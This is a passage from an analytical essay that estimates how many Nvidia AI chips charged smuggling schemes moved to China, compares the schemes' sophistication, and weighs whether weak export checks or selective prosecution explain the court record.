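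The table adds the other cases. The low column uses the higher price and counts only goods that reached China, according to prosecutors or a guilty plea. The high column uses the lower price and counts everything bought. For Hsu, Geng and Ho, the table uses reported chip counts instead of converting dollar amounts.

| Case | Basis | GPUs, low | GPUs, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw, March charges | $510 million diverted; $2.5 billion bought | 10,200 | 87,000 |
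| Lui | $300 million smuggled | 6,000 | 10,400 |
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million sold; arrival in China unproved | 0 | 13,600 |
| Hsu | Chips believed to have reached China, under the plea deal | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| Geng | Epoch AI's count | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Ho | A100s allegedly exported | 400 | 400 |
| Total | | About 20,000 | About 115,000 |

The total excludes four sets of charges. Nobody delivered any servers in the Zheng case. The network in the Gong and Yuan cases handled some of Hsu's GPUs, so adding its shipments could count them twice. The 74 servers in the Keelung case, with about 590 GPUs, may have moved in 2026. The December charges against Liaw and Shao include no total, and some of those servers may already be counted in the $2.5 billion.

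Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips by the end of 2025. The charged cases would be between 4% and 25% of that number. Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 211,000 to 1,086,000 chips, so the share could be anywhere from 2% to slightly more than half. The comparison with the CNAS figure for 2024 alone is even rougher, because prosecutors have not broken down Company-1's purchases by year.

The high-end figure of 25% partly reflects an assumption in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI used most of the same cases to build its total, and they account for about 99,000 of the 157,000 chips on its list. It then assumed that roughly a quarter of smuggling had come to light.

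At the same prices, the $3.2 billion missing in the Malaysian trade gap would buy 64,000 to 111,000 GPUs. This estimate does not depend on a guessed detection rate. Lui and Geng allegedly shipped through Malaysia, but their cases together account for at most 12,000 GPUs. If the gap consists of smuggled AI servers, most of that trade has not led to American charges.

### Skill on five criteria

A large scheme is not necessarily skilful. The next table compares the schemes by how many of five kinds of outsider they allegedly deceived (seller, customs, carrier, inspector and bank), whether an insider helped, what happened in any inspection, how long they ran, and how many GPUs reached China. The entries are based on allegations or press reports, except for what Hsu admitted. "Unknown" means that the information is missing from the public record and does not imply a failure.

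| Scheme | Outsiders deceived | Insider's help | Inspection | Duration | GPUs moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng | None for long | None alleged | Failed the chip maker's check | About a year | 0 |
| Ho | At least 1: customs | A licensed distributor | Unknown | About 2 years | 400 |
| Geng | At least 1: customs | None alleged | Unknown | Almost 3 years | About 1,600 |
| Hsu | 2: seller, customs | None alleged | Agents stopped the second order | 8 months | About 1,776 |
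| Gong and Yuan | At least 1: customs | None alleged | Undercover agent saw the relabelling | At least 2 months | Unknown |
| Lui | At least 1: sellers | None alleged | Unknown | At least 10 months | 6,000–10,400 |
| Singapore fraud case | At least 1: sellers | Unknown | Unknown | 2023–2024 | 0–13,600 |
| Liaw, March charges | At least 1: compliance staff | Two of the seller's managers | Outlasted a 2024 audit; hold followed the 2025 audit | Over 2 years | 10,200–87,000 |
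| Liaw, December charges | At least 1: compliance staff | The same two managers | Replicas used; results unknown | Since early 2025 or before | Unknown |
| Keelung case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 590 |
| Suspected: emptied data centres | 2: seller, inspector | Unknown | Reportedly passed | Unknown | Several thousand |
| Suspected: Megaspeed's own imports | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | 2023–2025 | 0–50,000 |
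| Suspected: brokers inside China | Unknown | Unknown | One order led to a visit by Nvidia; result unknown | Since at least 2024 | About 24,000 in three months |
| Suspected: Chinese-owned sellers in California | Perhaps none | Unknown | Unknown | 2024–2026 | Unknown |
| Suspected: servers seized in Malaysia | None for long | Unknown | Customs stopped the shipment | Unknown | 0 |
| Renting chips abroad | None needed | None needed | Not applicable | Unknown | 0 |

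The entry for Megaspeed's imports depends on an audit Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the government's request. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and the auditors found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Jensen Huang has said the company counted every one. But two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had allowed for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of these chips reaching China.

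The visit in the brokers' row was a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. According to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the size of a $120 million order for about 2,400 chips, which a man calling himself William was arranging, triggered the inspection. Epoch AI calculated the 24,000 chips in the same row from the *Financial Times* figure of $1 billion in sales over three months.

Liaw's was probably the most sophisticated of the charged schemes. It had help from inside the manufacturer, a large customer with a real office, and a prepared answer for inspectors. Zheng's scheme was the least sophisticated. When the supplier wanted more information about English's company in June 2023, Kelly said that a big competitor had a good website and published earnings reports. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago," according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.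 Both orders still failed.

The scheme involving the emptied data centres would rank above Liaw's on one criterion, because inspectors reportedly saw working servers there rather than replicas. But that account comes from six anonymous people, while the allegations against Liaw come from an indictment.

More skillful schemes did not consistently move more GPUs. Lui allegedly moved several thousand with false end-user papers, a real packing list and no known insider. The Gong network printed new labels for every GPU but lost more than $30 million in goods in two days. How much a scheme moved may have depended more on how many servers a manufacturer would sell to the buyer than on how well anyone hid them afterwards.

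### Whether courts see only the careless

The methods in court papers may be crude because better smugglers don't appear in those papers. Zheng assured Kelly in the "GPU Partnership" chat that "no one can hold it as evidence[] against us", but Kelly was still carrying the chat when he went through an airport about two years later. A group that met in person or deleted its messages might still be smuggling chips.

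Epoch AI makes a more careful version of this argument. It thinks most smuggling probably goes undetected, and that journalists have particular trouble learning about schemes a Chinese buyer runs entirely by itself, because a buyer that sets up its own foreign front doesn't have to advertise for customers, as a broker does. Epoch AI assumes such buyers account for about 18% of smuggled chips, with a range of 4% to 43%, although every diversion it knew about involved a middleman.

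The available accounts do not suggest that smugglers who have not been caught are much more skilful than those who have been charged, because the methods described are almost the same as those in the indictments. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters that they used several distributors and foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. CNAS calls these tactics simple. In The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, a source familiar with the practice describes front companies, doctored export papers and false labels.

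That evidence is limited because a smuggler who talks to a reporter may be careless too. The Chinese sellers also had less to fear than the American defendants. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that companies advertise restricted chips on their websites and in product catalogues, and that some claim to resell them to Russia.

Carelessness alone is also a poor explanation for how investigators learned of the schemes. Anonymous tips started the Singapore case and drew attention to English's orders. An employee informed on Yuan's company, and a logistics company's representative helped agents watch Gong's workers. A careful smuggler can avoid writing "China" in a chat, but still needs people to buy, store, pack and carry the servers, and any of them may talk. Tips should therefore expose even well-planned schemes if they involve many people.

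### Whether weak checks made crude methods enough

CNAS puts more weight on weak checks, arguing in 2025 that smuggling had grown large partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked the money to stop it. The bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, compared with an export enforcement budget of roughly $55 million a year. It also noted that AI chip companies had much less experience than the defence industry in selling sensitive goods.

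The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* goes further and calls the controls an "honour system", because they depend on what buyers declare and on the honesty of each intermediary. The article is a polemic, but the charged cases offer considerable support. Hsu bought $10.8 million worth of baseboards from an unoccupied address. Exports to Canada went through for two months with the classification field left blank. Grunewald observes that in most of the known cases, an obscure company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for and still got them.

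Company-1 is the largest example. Grunewald calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. If Bloomberg's sources are right that the company was OBON in Bangkok, that was a large part of Thailand's total capacity of a few hundred megawatts. The manufacturer could have worked this out from its own orders. According to The Next Web, prosecutors also allege that a company auditor who should have been at an inspection was elsewhere, enjoying himself at Company-1's expense. If so, the most elaborate deception depended partly on keeping the auditor away from the inspection.

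Nvidia disagrees that the checks are weak, and the failed orders in the Zheng case give it some support. Another crude method failed in October 2026, when Malaysia seized 30 servers that were being shipped from one Asian country to another and had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune. The use of replicas is also evidence that a signature is not always enough to pass the checks, because otherwise nobody would need to stage thousands of dummy servers.

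A better argument is that checks became harder to pass as orders grew. The sellers in the Hsu and Lui cases seem to have accepted a false statement about the end user. Company-1's growth led to two holds and two audits, and the conspirators allegedly responded with leases, a friendly auditor and finally replicas. William's order led to a visit from Nvidia. On this reading, most smugglers used simple methods because those were enough for small orders, and the ones who used elaborate schemes wanted thousands of servers under one customer's name.

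The published cases fit this pattern, but there are few of them. Lui's case fits least well because $300 million is a large amount. The indictment refers to manufacturers in the plural, so he may have spread his purchases among several of them to keep any one from seeing the total.

Some of these weaknesses may no longer exist. Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025. The Next Web reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget rose by 23% for fiscal year 2026, with money set aside for semiconductor enforcement, and exporters have needed licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand since November. Most of the charged conduct took place before these changes.

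### Whether the Liaw case shows that elaborate schemes fail

Officials tend to present the prosecutions as proof that enforcement reaches even complicated schemes. In the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement, Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, counted Liaw's scheme among those "disrupted". In December, M. Scott Proctor of the department's National Security Division said the wider case showed that prosecutors would "work tirelessly" against such conduct, according to the department.

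If the allegations in this case are true, investigators caught a group that had a company director, a cooperative customer and a warehouse full of replicas. That would disprove the strongest form of the first explanation, that only amateurs end up in court.

Officials use words such as "sophisticated" freely. Steven Schrank, a Homeland Security official, called the Zheng scheme "sophisticated," according to the Justice Department, though that scheme has the weakest record in the table. Officials announcing arrests have a reason to make the accused look capable, so their descriptions are a poor measure of skill.

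The timing also weakens the officials' case. Company-1 had been buying for more than a year when the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for the hold in August 2025, and at least 10,000 GPUs had allegedly gone to China that spring. The arrests came seven months after the hold. Epoch AI notes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. An elaborate scheme can therefore end in court after its organisers have achieved most of what they wanted.

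The case also provides no success rate, because the elaborate scheme that prosecutors found could be the only one or one of twenty. Since the indictment came long after the hold, other investigations may be under way that no one outside the government knows about. Epoch AI suggests that disrupting several large operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips in 2026, but its estimate stops at the end of 2025.

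Weak checks explain more of the evidence than either of the other two explanations. They explain why false statements worked in the smaller cases and why Company-1 could buy so much before anyone stopped it. The charged cases are almost certainly a somewhat biased sample too, but the public record cannot show whether the people who escaped were more careful or just luckier.

Data on where chips are located could help to tell the two apart. CNAS has proposed software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could require this proof from foreign buyers. A count of the chips whose owners failed to provide it would include those of smugglers who had never attracted a tip or written an incriminating message. Researchers could also use the count to estimate a detection rate, for which it would be a better basis than tax evasion.
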